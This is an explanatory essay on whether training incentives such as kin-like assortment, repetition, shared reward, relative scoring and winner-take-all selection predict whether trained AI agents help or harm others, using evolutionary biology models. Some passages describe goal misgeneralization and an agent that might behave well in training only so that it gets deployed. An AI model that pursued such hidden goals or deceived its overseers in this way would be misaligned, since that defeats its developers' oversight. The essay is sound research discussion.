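# Can Training Incentives Predict Whether an AI Agent Will Help or Harm Others?

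## What is being predicted, and from what?

AI agents are programs that take actions, such as moving characters through a simulated world, trading, negotiating, or writing and running code. Developers mostly train these agents instead of writing rules for their behavior. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries something, a scoring rule turns the outcome into a number called reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. Evolution-like training keeps a population of varying agents and copies the ones that score best, often while the agents interact with one another.

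In a shared environment, an agent's behaviour is called other-regarding if it raises or lowers another agent's welfare, whatever the motive. A developer would like to know in advance whether a trained agent will help or harm the people and programs it later deals with. This is hard because the developer chooses the training score but not the agent's aims, which form during training and which current methods cannot reliably identify in a large neural network.

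The developer does know the training game, which consists of the situations, the other agents and the scoring rule the agent trains under. Every training game has an incentive structure, meaning which acts toward others raise or lower an agent's score, given how the others act. The question is how much of an agent's later help and harm the developer can predict from that structure, without knowing what the agent wants.

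### How reward and selection shape an agent

The simplest reward-learning rules require no reasoning from the agent. In Cross learning, the agent has a probability of choosing each available action. It draws an action, receives a reward, and shifts the probability of repeating that action by an amount that depends on the reward. Selection, by contrast, acts on a population whose members each have a type and collect payoffs when they meet. Types that earn more than the average become more common. The standard description is the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows at a rate equal to that share times the gap between the type's payoff and the population's average payoff.

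Evolution and reinforcement learning are mathematically related. The same list of numbers can describe the share of each type in a population or the probability of each action in an agent's policy. Drawing a random member of the population is then the same operation as sampling an action from the policy, an equivalence on which *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) relies. The numbers can also change in the same way. As the step size of cross learning shrinks to zero, its path converges to the path of the replicator equation. *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) restates this result, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) credits it to Börgers and Sarin in 1997. This is a large part of why evidence about evolved animals might bear on trained software. But the theorem covers a very simple learner taking tiny steps in a two-player game with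 a fixed table of payoffs. For a large neural network that trains on thousands of different tasks, the comparison with evolution is an analogy that needs its own evidence.

Reward and selection also share a limitation, which is that they respond to an agent's actions but not directly to the reasons for them. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training forms an AI's aims, describes this using "cognitive patterns", computations inside the agent that influence its actions. Suppose a circuit makes a cleaning robot more likely to grab nearby trash. If grabbing trash earns reward, training strengthens that circuit, and it would equally strengthen any other circuit that produced the same grabbing. Training can therefore strengthen a pattern that pursues something merely correlated with a high score. An agent's proxy is what it actually pursues after training,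 having earned a high score by pursuing it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) describes an agent that moves around a grid, earning a point for each apple it collects while monsters chase it. Shields protect it from the monsters but never earn points. The researchers trained agents on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were a constant threat and picking up shields was essential. In longer episodes the monsters run out, and an agent that wanted apples would then ignore the shields, but these agents kept collecting them. The scoring rule was correct and counted only apples throughout. In *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a later discussion of how the cases came about, the researchers say they had this mechanism in mind from the beginning. The example therefore shows that agents can learn a proxy goal like collecting shields, but it is little evidence of how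 often they do. The researchers came across two of their other examples in existing systems, where they had not tried to produce the behavior.

A preference for shields harms nobody, but an agent could learn a harmful preference if high scores correlate with how well or badly another agent does. This may happen when agents compete for the same food, a set-up that Richard Ngo considers in *Multi-agent safety* (2020) as a possible route to general intelligence.

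### Effects on self and other

Biologists classify social acts by their effects on the actor and the recipient. The scheme goes back to W. D. Hamilton's work in the 1960s, and West, Griffin and Gardner set it out as a two-by-two table in *Social semantics* (2007).

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit | Selfishness |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism | Spite |

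Altruism in this sense is helping another at a net cost to oneself, and spite is harming another at a net cost to oneself. West and colleagues attach two conditions. First, they count costs and benefits over a whole lifetime, so an animal that feeds a neighbour today and gets more back next week has performed an act of mutual benefit. Second, they measure effects in absolute terms, by whether the actor ends up with more or fewer surviving offspring, not by whether it does better than its neighbours. The analogue for a trained agent would be its own payoff rather than its rank. Some developers use relative scoring, which rewards an agent for how it compares with others. Under such a rule, an agent can raise its score by giving up resources to make a rival lose more, but by the table's definitions that act is still spite.

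The table leaves out purpose as well as motive. West and colleagues give the example of an elephant producing dung, which benefits both the elephant and the dung beetle that uses it. They don't call this cooperation, because they use the term only for behaviour that selection favoured at least partly for its effect on the recipient. Harm can also be incidental, meaning a side effect of pursuing something else with no wish to harm. For example, an agent that strips a field of food leaves its neighbours hungry, but it would have stripped the field even if it had no neighbours.

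### Motives, and a number for them

Altruism and spite mean something different when they describe motives rather than behavior. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* defines altruism as intrinsically valuing improvements in other agents' fitness, and spite as intrinsically valuing reductions in it. An agent that cares nothing for others may still help them because it gets something in return, and an agent that would enjoy a rival's ruin may never cause it because it would lose too much itself. Researchers who study spite in people use separate names for the two senses. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* follows earlier theory in distinguishing psychological spite from evolutionary spite, where harm to non-relatives benefits the actor's own relatives. Confirmed cases of evolutionary spite are extremely rare,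 in part because it is hard to show that an apparently spiteful animal gets nothing back later.

A simple formula makes the motives comparable. Suppose an agent acts so as to maximise

own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff,

where *a* is the weight it puts on how the other fares. Damer and Gini, who study how agents can learn to cooperate, let this weight run from −1 to 1. At 1 the agent wants the largest total for both players, at 0 it is indifferent to the other, and at −1 it is spiteful: a point lost by the other is worth as much to it as a point of its own. The formula separates two quantities that are easy to run together. The training game scores the payoff. The agent acts on the weighted sum, and nothing guarantees that the two agree.

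Indifference and spite can produce the same harm, but they differ in what the agent will sacrifice to cause it. An indifferent agent that takes a neighbour's food will stop once there is an easier meal elsewhere, while a spiteful agent will accept some loss to keep the neighbour hungry. A single fixed *a* is a crude summary because real ill will is often conditional. For this reason, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, count an agent as spiteful if it wants to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake under at least some conditions.

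### The donation game

Much of the theory relies on a small game called the donation game, in which two players each decide whether to give. A player who gives loses *c*, and the other player gains *b*, where *b* is larger than *c*. With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other gives | Other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Gives** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Keeps** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

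A player earns one point more by keeping than by giving, whatever the other player does. It gets 3 points instead of 2 if the other gives, and 0 instead of −1 if the other keeps. The game therefore has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both keep. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can raise its own payoff by changing its strategy alone. Both players would earn more if both gave, but neither can bring that about alone.

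Selection leads to the same outcome. Suppose a share *x* of a large population gives, the rest keep, and pairs form at random. A giver earns 3*x* − 1 on average, a keeper earns 3*x*, and the population's average is 2*x*. By the replicator equation, the share of givers changes at the rate *x*(3*x* − 1 − 2*x*), which simplifies to −*x*(1 − *x*). This rate is negative whenever both types are present, so the share of givers falls toward zero. The average payoff, which would be 2 points if everyone gave, falls toward zero with it.

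Biologists routinely use equilibria in this way. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) explains that they can predict where evolution will end by examining the equilibria of the underlying game, and that they look in particular for evolutionarily stable states, in which selection alone keeps mutants from altering the population. However, a population or a set of learners may cycle or behave chaotically without ever reaching an equilibrium, and for some learning rules theory guarantees only that average behaviour over time settles, as *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes. Many games also have several equilibria, in which case the incentive structure alone does not determine which one the agents will reach.

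An agent's choices in the donation game may reveal little about *a*, the weight it places on the other's payoff. Giving lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so it is worth −1 + 3*a* to the agent, which gives only if *a* is above one third. Suppose the agent can also sacrifice 1 point to make the other lose 3. It will do that only if *a* is below minus one third. Agents with weights of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 will do neither, so we can't tell them apart with these payoffs, however long we watch. If sacrificing 1 point instead changes the other's payoff by 10, the agent with weight 0.2 gives, the agent with weight −0.2 harms, and the indifferent agent still does neither.

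### Three predictions of rising difficulty

An agent's behaviour inside its training game is the easiest to predict. All three agents in the last example score equally well there, so someone who knows the payoffs can predict what they will do there without knowing their motives. This assumes that training has found the high-scoring behaviour. *The behavioral selection model* points out that current language models hardly behave optimally by this standard. Many probably never learn ways of cheating the score that training would in theory have favoured, because they never try them during training.

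Predicting what the agent values is harder, because very different values can earn the same score in training. The same essay describes several that would do equally well in a simple model of training. An agent might want reward itself. It might have some other long-term goal and behave well in training only in order to be deployed. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow motives, each of which earns reward on some of the training tasks. Which of these an agent ends up with therefore depends on other factors, including what the model absorbed from human text before reinforcement learning began, how simple a motive is to represent, and how quickly the agent can act on it. Developers also influence the outcome when they test a model and discard it if they dislike what they see. Inferring values from behaviour is a general problem. Villin and Dimitrakakis observe in *Inference of Altruism and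 Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* that without explicit knowledge of people's underlying preferences, judging whether their behaviour is appropriate becomes guesswork.

The hardest and most consequential thing to predict is how the agent will act in new situations, outside its training distribution (the situations it met in training and how often it met each). *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay, stresses that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive behind it.

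In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) work out when training can produce an agent that pursues a proxy instead of the intended goal. In their example, a mouse is trained in mazes where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese require nearly the same moves. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only one training maze in a hundred distinguishes the two goals, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most one point in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training stops somewhat short of the best possible score. If that gap is 0.01 or more, training can accept the corner-seeking mouse, which then fails regularly in mazes where the cheese is mostly elsewhere. The theorem shows that this can happen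 but not how likely it is, because the model leaves out any tendency of the learner to prefer one goal over another.

The same arithmetic applies if we replace the cheese with another agent's welfare. If helping a partner and merely appearing to help require different actions in one training situation in a hundred, the score barely distinguishes an agent that cares about the partner from one that cares about appearances.

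If developers could read or choose an agent's proxies, they would have little need for such forecasts, because they could check for ill will directly and remove it. As long as they can do neither, the training game may be the only thing they can adjust, by changing which agents meet, what earns points, and whether a rival's loss counts as a gain. These changes are useful only if their effect on the unknown proxies is somewhat predictable, which Macé and colleagues consider unproven but not ruled out. Forecasts could also fail for reasons unrelated to scoring. The follow-up essay acknowledges that the selection model leaves out an AI's reflection on its own aims, which might be the dominant cause of its motives, and expects cultural processes among AIs to matter too once AIs can sustain them. If so, even a perfect account of the training game would describe only an agent's initial motives.

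## When does a training game reward helping others?

Nobody ends up giving in the donation game when players meet at random, meet only once, and are scored only on their own payoff. Changing one of those conditions can make helping raise the giver's score. Giving takes 1 point from the giver and adds 3 to the partner, so at least a third of the partner's gain has to return to the giver's score. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) reviews several mechanisms that can do this and gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that helping must exceed under each. The thresholds are similar, but the mechanisms differ a good deal in which partners an agent has reason to help.

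### Meeting one's own type

Assortment is the degree to which agents meet others of their own type more often than chance would give. Call it *r*. Suppose that with probability *r* an agent's partner is certain to be of its own type, and that otherwise the partner comes at random from a population in which a share *x* gives. A giver then meets another giver with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*x*, and a keeper meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*x*. Their average payoffs are:

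- giver: 3(*r* + (1 − *r*)*x*) − 1
- keeper: 3(1 − *r*)*x*

The terms in *x* cancel, so a giver earns 3*r* − 1 more than a non-giver. This difference is positive whenever *r* is above one third, however rare givers are. For any benefit *b* and cost *c*, giving earns more when *rb* > *c*, which biologists call Hamilton's rule.

Hamilton (1964) derived the rule in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* by counting copies of genes. A gene that makes an animal help its full sibling can spread because the sibling has a one-in-two chance of carrying the same gene by descent. The chance is one in four for a half-sibling and one in eight for a cousin. Hamilton called the quantity that selection tends to increase "inclusive fitness". It is an individual's own reproduction, excluding the effects of its neighbours' behaviour, plus its effects on each neighbour's reproduction multiplied by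 *r*. In the donation game, selection would favour giving to a full sibling but not to a half-sibling, because half of the recipient's gain of 3 is more than the giver's loss of 1, while a quarter of it is less.

In the algebra above, *r* need not come from family ties. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, imagined a set of linked genes that gives its bearers a visible feature, the ability to notice it in others, and a tendency to help whoever has it. Staying near one's birthplace can also raise *r*, because neighbours then tend to be alike. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied players who interact only with their neighbours in a network. They found that *b*/*c* must exceed the average number of neighbours for givers to prevail, so givers in our game can prevail if players have fewer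 than three neighbours each.

Now suppose a developer trains several versions of an AI model, lets each version play only against copies of itself, and selects the version that scores best. Here *r* is 1. A version that gives earns 2 points per game and a version that keeps earns 0, so the developer selects the version that gives.

It matters that the developer compares whole versions. Suppose a single model plays against its own copy and gives with probability *p*, each copy choosing independently. A copy earns 3*p* − 1 on average when it gives and 3*p* when it keeps. A learning algorithm that credits each copy only with its own reward will strengthen keeping, even though both copies end up worse off. Pairing a model with identical partners therefore doesn't ensure that training rewards giving if the algorithm treats the partner's behaviour as fixed. Hamilton noticed a similar weakness in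 clones. A new selfish mutation gains immediately because its first carrier's neighbours lack it, and its spread slows only when it is common enough for carriers to exploit one another.

Whether a training game rewards giving also depends on which agents' scores are compared. In *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, Traulsen and Nowak (2006) modelled a population of groups in which a group that grows large enough can split, and another group then dies out. Groups of givers grow faster than groups of keepers, but keepers do better than givers within any mixed group. With weak selection and rare splits, givers can spread if *b*/*c* exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* is the number of groups. In our game, this condition holds when the maximum group size is less than twice the number of groups. If a developer copied only the best scorer within each group,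 givers would lose the advantage of faster group growth and die out.

Assortment rewards an agent for helping its own type, but the agent may learn to respond to a cue that usually identifies that type. Hamilton cites Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls, which accept a strange chick in the nest for two or three days after hatching but drive it away by the end of the first week, as their own chicks become mobile. Noddies, terns that nest in trees, never learn to recognise their young, whereas ground-nesting sooty terns learn to recognise theirs within four days. Until chicks can wander, those in the nest are usually the parent's own, but a bird that relies on this cue will feed whatever an experimenter puts there.

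Hamilton's rule doesn't favor helping strangers. It also covers taking from others. An animal gains by taking from a relative if it can use at least a fraction *r* of what the relative loses. That fraction is a half for a full sibling and zero for a stranger, so any gain to the taker is enough to favor taking from a stranger, however large the stranger's loss.

### How general is Hamilton's rule?

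In *The Evolution of Eusociality* (2010), Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson discussed insect colonies in which some members give up breeding to help others breed. They argued that Hamilton's rule holds only under narrow assumptions, including weak selection and additive effects, and that ordinary models of natural selection can explain such colonies without inclusive fitness. In 2011, more than 130 biologists signed a reply arguing that inclusive fitness theory is as general as the genetic theory of natural selection and has made successful predictions, for instance about the ratio of males to females that animals produce.

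Much of this disagreement is about what *b* and *c* stand for. Suppose that two players who both give receive an extra point each, because their gifts work better together. The giver's advantage is now 4*r* − 1 + (1 − *r*)*x*, where *x* is the share of the population that already gives. At *r* = 0.2, giving would always lose under the original rule, with its benefit of 3 and cost of 1. With the extra point, giving wins when *x* is above a quarter and loses when it is below, so no single threshold for *r* is correct for every population.

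Defenders can make the rule always hold by redefining *b* and *c* as average effects, estimated statistically from the current population. But *b* and *c* then change as givers become more common, and computing them requires most of the information the rule was supposed to supply. Critics say this version predicts nothing, while defenders value it for separating what an act does for the actor from what it does for others who share the actor's genes. The critics' point seems more important for forecasting what a training game rewards. A developer who knows the payoffs can calculate the scores directly, and the simple rule is a good shortcut only where effects roughly add.

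The dispute over insects is partly separate. Hamilton had suggested that ants, bees and wasps are prone to form colonies because full sisters share three quarters of their genes, more than a mother shares with her daughter. He also saw a difficulty with honeybees, whose queens mate with about eight males. By his formula, this lowers the average relatedness between sisters to about 0.31. In another 2011 reply, *Only Full-Sibling Families Evolved Eusociality*, Jacobus Boomsma and colleagues argued that sterile workers first arose in families whose queens had a single mate, and that multiple mating came later. If so, high relatedness was important at the start, though this doesn't settle how general the mathematics is.

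### Meeting again

Robert Trivers proposed in 1971 that helping a non-relative can benefit the helper if the two are likely to meet again. If *w* is the chance, after each round, that the same two players will play another, a match lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Tit-for-tat, the strategy that won two computer tournaments held by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, helps in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

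Two tit-for-tat players give in every round and earn 2/(1 − *w*) each. A player who always keeps gets 3 points from a tit-for-tat partner in the first round and nothing after that. Tit-for-tat therefore does at least as well if 2/(1 − *w*) is at least 3, that is, if *w* is at least one third, or *c*/*b* in general. The same threshold applies to a player who keeps once and then makes amends, because that player saves 1 point now and, with probability *w*, loses 3 in the next round.

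This condition determines whether tit-for-tat can persist once it is common. When it is rare, it mostly meets keepers and loses a point to each. If *w* is one half, tit-for-tat outscores keepers only after it makes up more than half the population, whereas at *w* = 0.9 about 6 percent is enough. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1981) that a cluster of relatives could give tit-for-tat its start. Without such a start, a population of keepers will go on keeping, so the same repeated game has several equilibria.

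One accidental refusal between tit-for-tat players can also set off a long run of retaliation. Nowak describes two strategies that recover better from mistakes. Generous tit-for-tat forgives a refusal with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two-thirds in our game. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. If it accidentally refuses a partner who always gives, it receives 3 points, a good result, so it keeps refusing. Repetition gives an agent a reason to help partners who will respond to being refused, but it doesn't protect partners who always give.

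The partner must also be able to give something back. If the most it can return is *b*′, the game rewards helping it only when *w* × *b*′ is greater than *c*, so our game never rewards helping a partner who can return at most 1 point, whatever the value of *w*. A partner who cannot recognise the agent later is in effect a stranger, however often they meet. The incentive also disappears if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to give in that round, so neither loses anything by keeping in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

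### A share in the partner's payoff

A developer can avoid depending on future meetings by putting the partner's payoff into the agent's score. Suppose the score is

(1 − *s*) × own payoff + *s* × partner's payoff.

Giving then lowers the agent's score by 1 − *s* through its own payoff and raises it by 3*s* through its partner's, so the score rises overall if *s* is above one quarter. In general, *s* must exceed *c*/(*b* + *c*). This is equivalent to Hamilton's threshold of one third, because at *s* = 1/4 the agent's own payoff has a weight of three quarters, so the partner's counts one third as much. Giving is still altruism by the earlier definition, because the agent's own payoff falls while its score rises.

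The threshold depends on the game. *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences, and Networked Minds* (Grund, Waloszek and Helbing, 2013) applies the same weighting to simulated agents' preferences, but not to their reproduction. In its game, two helpers earn 1 each and two refusers earn 0, while a refuser who meets a helper gets 1.1 and the helper loses 1. By the paper's formula, an agent needs a weight of only about 0.05 on its partner's payoff to help a partner who helps, but about 0.48 to help one who refuses. In the donation game, the two thresholds are equal because helping reduces the helper's payoff by the same amount whatever the partner does.

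In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) made the weight depend on the partner. Each of 64 simulated agents had its own six-part genetic code. Its reward was its own payoff plus the partner's payoff multiplied by *h*, the fraction of the code that the two shared. The agents learned a separate response to each partner by trial and error, and they came to help those for whom *h* was above *c*/*b*. When they were rewarded only for their own payoffs, none of them helped. These results are unsurprising for such simple learners, but they show that the threshold applies to reward learning as well as to selection over generations.

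Sharing the score among many partners weakens the incentive to help. Suppose *s* applies to the average payoff of *n* partners and the agent can help only one of them at a time. That partner's 3 points add 3*s*/*n* to the agent's reward, so helping raises the agent's reward only if *s* is above *n*/(*n* + 3). This threshold rises from one quarter with one partner to three quarters with nine.

Shared reward can cover powerless partners because they don't need to be able to repay the agent. But someone must include them in the score and measure their payoffs. Anyone left out has a weight of zero, as do agents with no genes in common in Rosseau and colleagues' scheme. The researchers expect such agents to be indifferent to each other while resources are plentiful.

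### Reputation and the choice of partners

Reputation can reward help between players who will never meet again. Let *q* be the chance that a player knows its partner's reputation, and suppose that helpers give to everyone except those they know to be keepers. Two helpers earn 2 points each. A keeper who meets a helper gets 3 points if the helper doesn't know its reputation, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise gets nothing. Among helpers, a helper therefore does better than a keeper if 2 is greater than 3(1 − *q*), which means *q* is above one third. In general, *q* must again be greater than *c*/*b*.

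Reputation can make it worthwhile to help someone who has nothing to offer, because the return comes from third parties. Nowak gives the example of people donating to charities that don't donate to them. But reputation gives no reason to help when nobody can observe the act, and those who find out about it must also approve. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) models the evolution of the social norms by which players judge one another. The norm that emerged gives a good reputation to players who help those with good reputations or refuse to help those with bad ones, and a bad reputation to players who do the opposite. Under this norm, a player who helps someone with a bad reputation loses its own good reputation as well as what it gave.

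If agents can choose their partners, reputation also affects whom they meet. A giver does better than a keeper if its probability of getting a giving partner exceeds the keeper's by more than one third. This is the same assortment calculation as before, with partner choice in place of kinship.

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried a version of this in which the researchers chose which agents played together. In their game Cleanup, five agents collect apples, which stop growing unless some agents leave the field to clean a polluted water supply. Cleaning earns no reward. The researchers ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in the last episode and grouped those of similar rank. With this grouping alone, the agents' total reward stayed near zero, as it did with random grouping. It became high only when each agent also had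 an inner reward that depended on how the other players were doing and that evolution could adjust. This is probably because the agents learned from rewards within an episode, while the benefit of being grouped with agents that cleaned more came only in later episodes. Selection over many episodes could act on that benefit.

Agents also did well under random matching when all five players in a game had the same inner reward and the researchers selected inner rewards by the group's total. This arrangement didn't require anyone to know who had been cooperative.

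When agents choose their partners, they reward whatever behavior they can observe, which may be a poor measure of help. In a second game, Harvest, agents can ruin a field by picking its apples too fast. Wang and colleagues ranked an agent as more cooperative the further its earnings fell below the average, so an agent that was bad at finding apples would also have ranked as cooperative. The incentive to treat a partner well also depends on the partner's alternatives. If the partner has no one else to choose and nobody else is watching, an agent can refuse to help it and still keep it as a partner.

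## When does a training game reward harming others?

An agent with no reason to want harm can still do a great deal of it if it pursues something scarce and its score ignores what others lose. Suppose five agents pick apples in one field. Any of them can strip a branch for one extra apple now, worth 1 point, but the tree then bears four fewer apples later. The five would have shared those four equally, so each loses 0.8 points. The picker still gains 0.2 points overall, while each of the other four loses 0.8. If all five strip a branch, each gains 1 point and loses 4.

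A lone agent would bear the whole loss of 4, so it would not strip the branch. With *n* agents in the field, the picker bears only 4/*n*, so it gains from stripping the branch when there are more than four agents. The harm to the others is a side effect, and it occurs only because the trees don't recover fully. Very little concern for others would prevent it. With five agents, the picker's four neighbours lose 3.2 points between them, so the picker would stop if it put a weight of just over one sixteenth on each neighbour's payoff.

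Deliberate harm can be ordinary self-interest. *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001) lists several cases that look malicious but that Hamilton attributed to selfishness. In one group of mosquitoes, larvae kill other larvae nearby, without eating them, shortly before turning into pupae. A pupa is helpless, and a surviving larva might eat it. The first corn earworm caterpillar in an ear of maize eats all later arrivals, even though the ear has enough food for two or more. Hamilton suggested that the habit evolved in ancestral maize, whose ears may have had enough food for only one. If so, the killing has continued after the scarcity that made it useful ended, much as the agents in the shield example kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

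### When a rival's loss raises the score

Suppose an agent can give up *c* of its own payoff to make another agent lose *d*, and gains nothing directly from doing so. If the score counts only the agent's own payoff and nobody responds later, the harm lowers the score by *c*, however large *d* is. The harm raises the score only if something else adds more than *c* to it.

Relative scoring can do this. Suppose *N* agents share an arena, and each agent's score is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its *N* − 1 rivals. Harming one rival lowers the agent's own payoff by *c* and lowers the rivals' average by *d*/(*N* − 1). The score therefore changes by

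*d*/(*N* − 1) − *c*,

and the harm pays when *d*/(*N* − 1) is greater than *c*. The table uses *c* = 1 and *d* = 6 for harm, and the donation game's cost of 1 and benefit of 3 for giving.

| Agents in the arena | Harming one rival | Harming every rival | Giving to one rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +5 | +5 | −4 |
| 4 | +1 | +5 | −2 |
| 7 | 0 | +5 | −1.5 |
| 10 | −0.33 | +5 | −1.33 |

Harming one rival raises an agent's score in an arena of four agents, makes no difference in an arena of seven, and lowers it in an arena of ten. The incentive disappears in larger arenas because one rival's loss barely changes the average. It remains at any size when a single act harms every rival at once. For example, an agent that gives up 1 point to poison a water supply, making every rival lose 6, raises its relative score by 5 however many rivals there are. Relative scoring also makes giving less attractive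 than it was under plain scoring, where it lowered the giver's score by only 1 point.

An agent that maximised its score under this rule would act as if it had a motive of the kind in the earlier formula, with a weight of −1/(*N* − 1) on each rival's payoff. With two agents, the weight is −1, the fully spiteful end of the scale. Including the agent itself in the average makes no important difference, because it only shrinks every score by the same factor.

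Relative scores can reward harm that leaves every agent worse off. Suppose each of four agents in a ring gives up 1 point to make the next one lose 6. Each ends up 7 points worse off, but their relative scores are all zero, the same as if they had left each other alone. A developer who watched only the relative scores would therefore miss the loss. If one agent stops harming its neighbour and the others continue, its relative score falls to −1.

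### Copying only the winner

Many selection schemes reward whoever comes first, by any margin. Suppose a developer copies only the top scorer among ten agents. The leader has 20 points, the runner-up has 16, and no other agent has more than 12. If the runner-up gives up 1 point to reduce the leader's score by 6, it wins by 15 to 14. Under the averaging rule, the same act would have lowered the runner-up's score by a third of a point.

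The number of agents no longer matters much here. The incentive to harm depends on how many of them have a chance of winning and how close their scores are. The runner-up would waste its point by harming any of the other eight, and an agent with 5 points could not win by harming any single rival. When scores are still uncertain, a leader can also gain by lowering the runner-up's score. Macé and colleagues use this kind of selection as their example of training that favours spite. If only the highest fitness counts, lowering another player's fitness raises one's own chance of having the highest.

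Prizes create the same incentive for people who submit programs to a tournament. Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, from the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to make their opponent lose 100 points, without losing any themselves or being detected. A player paid in proportion to its own points has no reason to do this, but a player who wants a high rank always does, and would even give up a few of its own points to do it. With only two entrants, one side's gain is the other's loss. With many entrants, the incentive weakens because a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a serious rival. It returns in full if just two entrants can realistically win and can recognise each other.

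Oesterheld guesses that this has mattered little in past tournaments, because their simple games offer few ways to hurt an opponent without losing many points oneself. He expects more such opportunities in complex environments. Axelrod's tournaments do show how much the scoring rule matters. Tit-for-tat keeps only after its partner has kept, so it can never finish a match with more points than its partner. It came first because Axelrod added up points over many matches, and it would have scored zero if he had counted only matches won.

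### Small populations

Evolution-like training can reward agents for doing better than others even when the score doesn't compare them. If the population has a fixed number of places, an agent can leave more copies only if others leave fewer. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) shows that in a finite population, a player using a stable strategy acts partly to raise its own payoff and partly to lower its competitors' payoffs. The second part grows as the population shrinks. It disappears in the standard theory, which assumes an infinite population, where a single player has a negligible effect on the competition.

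Hamilton had reached a similar result through genetics in 1970. He showed that a harmful act can spread even if it lowers the actor's own fitness, provided its victims are less likely than a random member of the population to carry the actor's genes. Relatedness is then negative, so in Hamilton's rule the victim's loss counts in favour of the act. Hamilton had earlier thought selection could never favour spite, and Foster and colleagues say he changed his mind after discussions with George Price.

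Suppose a spiteful type can recognise everyone who is not of its type and harms only them. Under Hamilton's condition, it can spread only if its share of the population is above *c*/(*c* + *d*), which is one seventh with our numbers. When the type is rare, removing one outsider mostly makes room for other outsiders. Such spite therefore has trouble getting started, whereas giving with enough assortment can spread however rare givers are. Spite gets started more easily if the actor loses almost nothing by doing harm. For example, red fire ant workers that carry a certain gene variant kill queens that lack it. The workers are sterile, so they have no offspring of their own to lose.

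Negative relatedness can also arise without any recognition. If we measure relatedness against the whole population, including the actor, everyone else is slightly less like the actor than average. In a population of *N*, relatedness is −1/(*N* − 1), the same weight that relative scoring puts on each rival. Several biologists concluded that small populations favour indiscriminate spite. *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (Knowlton and Parker, 1979) applied the idea to animals that hold larger territories than they need and so keep others out.

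In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) accept the earlier calculations but argue that the harm is selfish rather than spiteful. In their version of the territory model, as in the earlier work, the stable territory size is inversely proportional to the size of the population. But they count surviving offspring, and by that measure animals benefit from enlarging their territories because harming rivals leaves more room for their own offspring. They reserve the term "spite" for cases where the actor picks out victims who are genetically less like it. As a possible case of extreme selfishness, they cite male fig wasps, which fight over the females inside a fig and fight much harder when there are few males.

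The disagreement is about whether to count points or copies. An agent that gives up 1 point to make a rival lose 6 has harmed the rival at a net loss to itself if we count points, but has acted selfishly if we count the copies that selection makes of it. A developer can predict the act either way. The label matters more for predicting what the agent might do later, because an agent that harms others to get ahead has no reason to continue once selection stops.

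### When neighbours are competitors

Assortment favours helping, but it can also make relatives compete with each other. *Altruism in viscous populations* (Taylor, 1992) models females who breed on small patches. Their offspring either leave for distant patches or stay, and then everyone on a patch competes for a fixed number of breeding places.

Suppose each patch has two females that reproduce without mating, and half of all offspring stay on the patch where they were born. By Taylor's formula, a female's average relatedness to the offspring born on her patch, including her own, is 4/7. Now suppose she gives up one offspring to produce two others, one for herself and one for her neighbour. Weighted by relatedness, the two are worth 8/7, so after subtracting the one she gave up, she seems to gain 1/7. But the patch now has one extra offspring. Half the time it stays and takes a breeding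 place from another, and half the time the displaced offspring was also born on the patch, with relatedness 4/7. The expected loss, weighted by relatedness, is ½ × ½ × 4/7 = 1/7, which cancels the gain.

Taylor proved that the two effects cancel exactly for any patch size and any rate of dispersal. The act spreads only if the helper herself gains more from it than she loses, just as it would among strangers. But if offspring help each other just before they disperse, many of the extra survivors compete elsewhere, and selection can favour altruism.

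Queller, in *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994), showed that Hamilton's rule still holds if relatedness is measured against local competitors instead of the whole population. By this measure, a neighbour who is no more closely related to an agent than its other competitors has zero relatedness to it, however many genes they share. If the neighbour is less closely related than the others, its relatedness is negative, and selection can favour harming it. A developer who pairs similar agents to encourage helping could therefore lose the whole effect by making the paired agents compete for the same places in the next generation.

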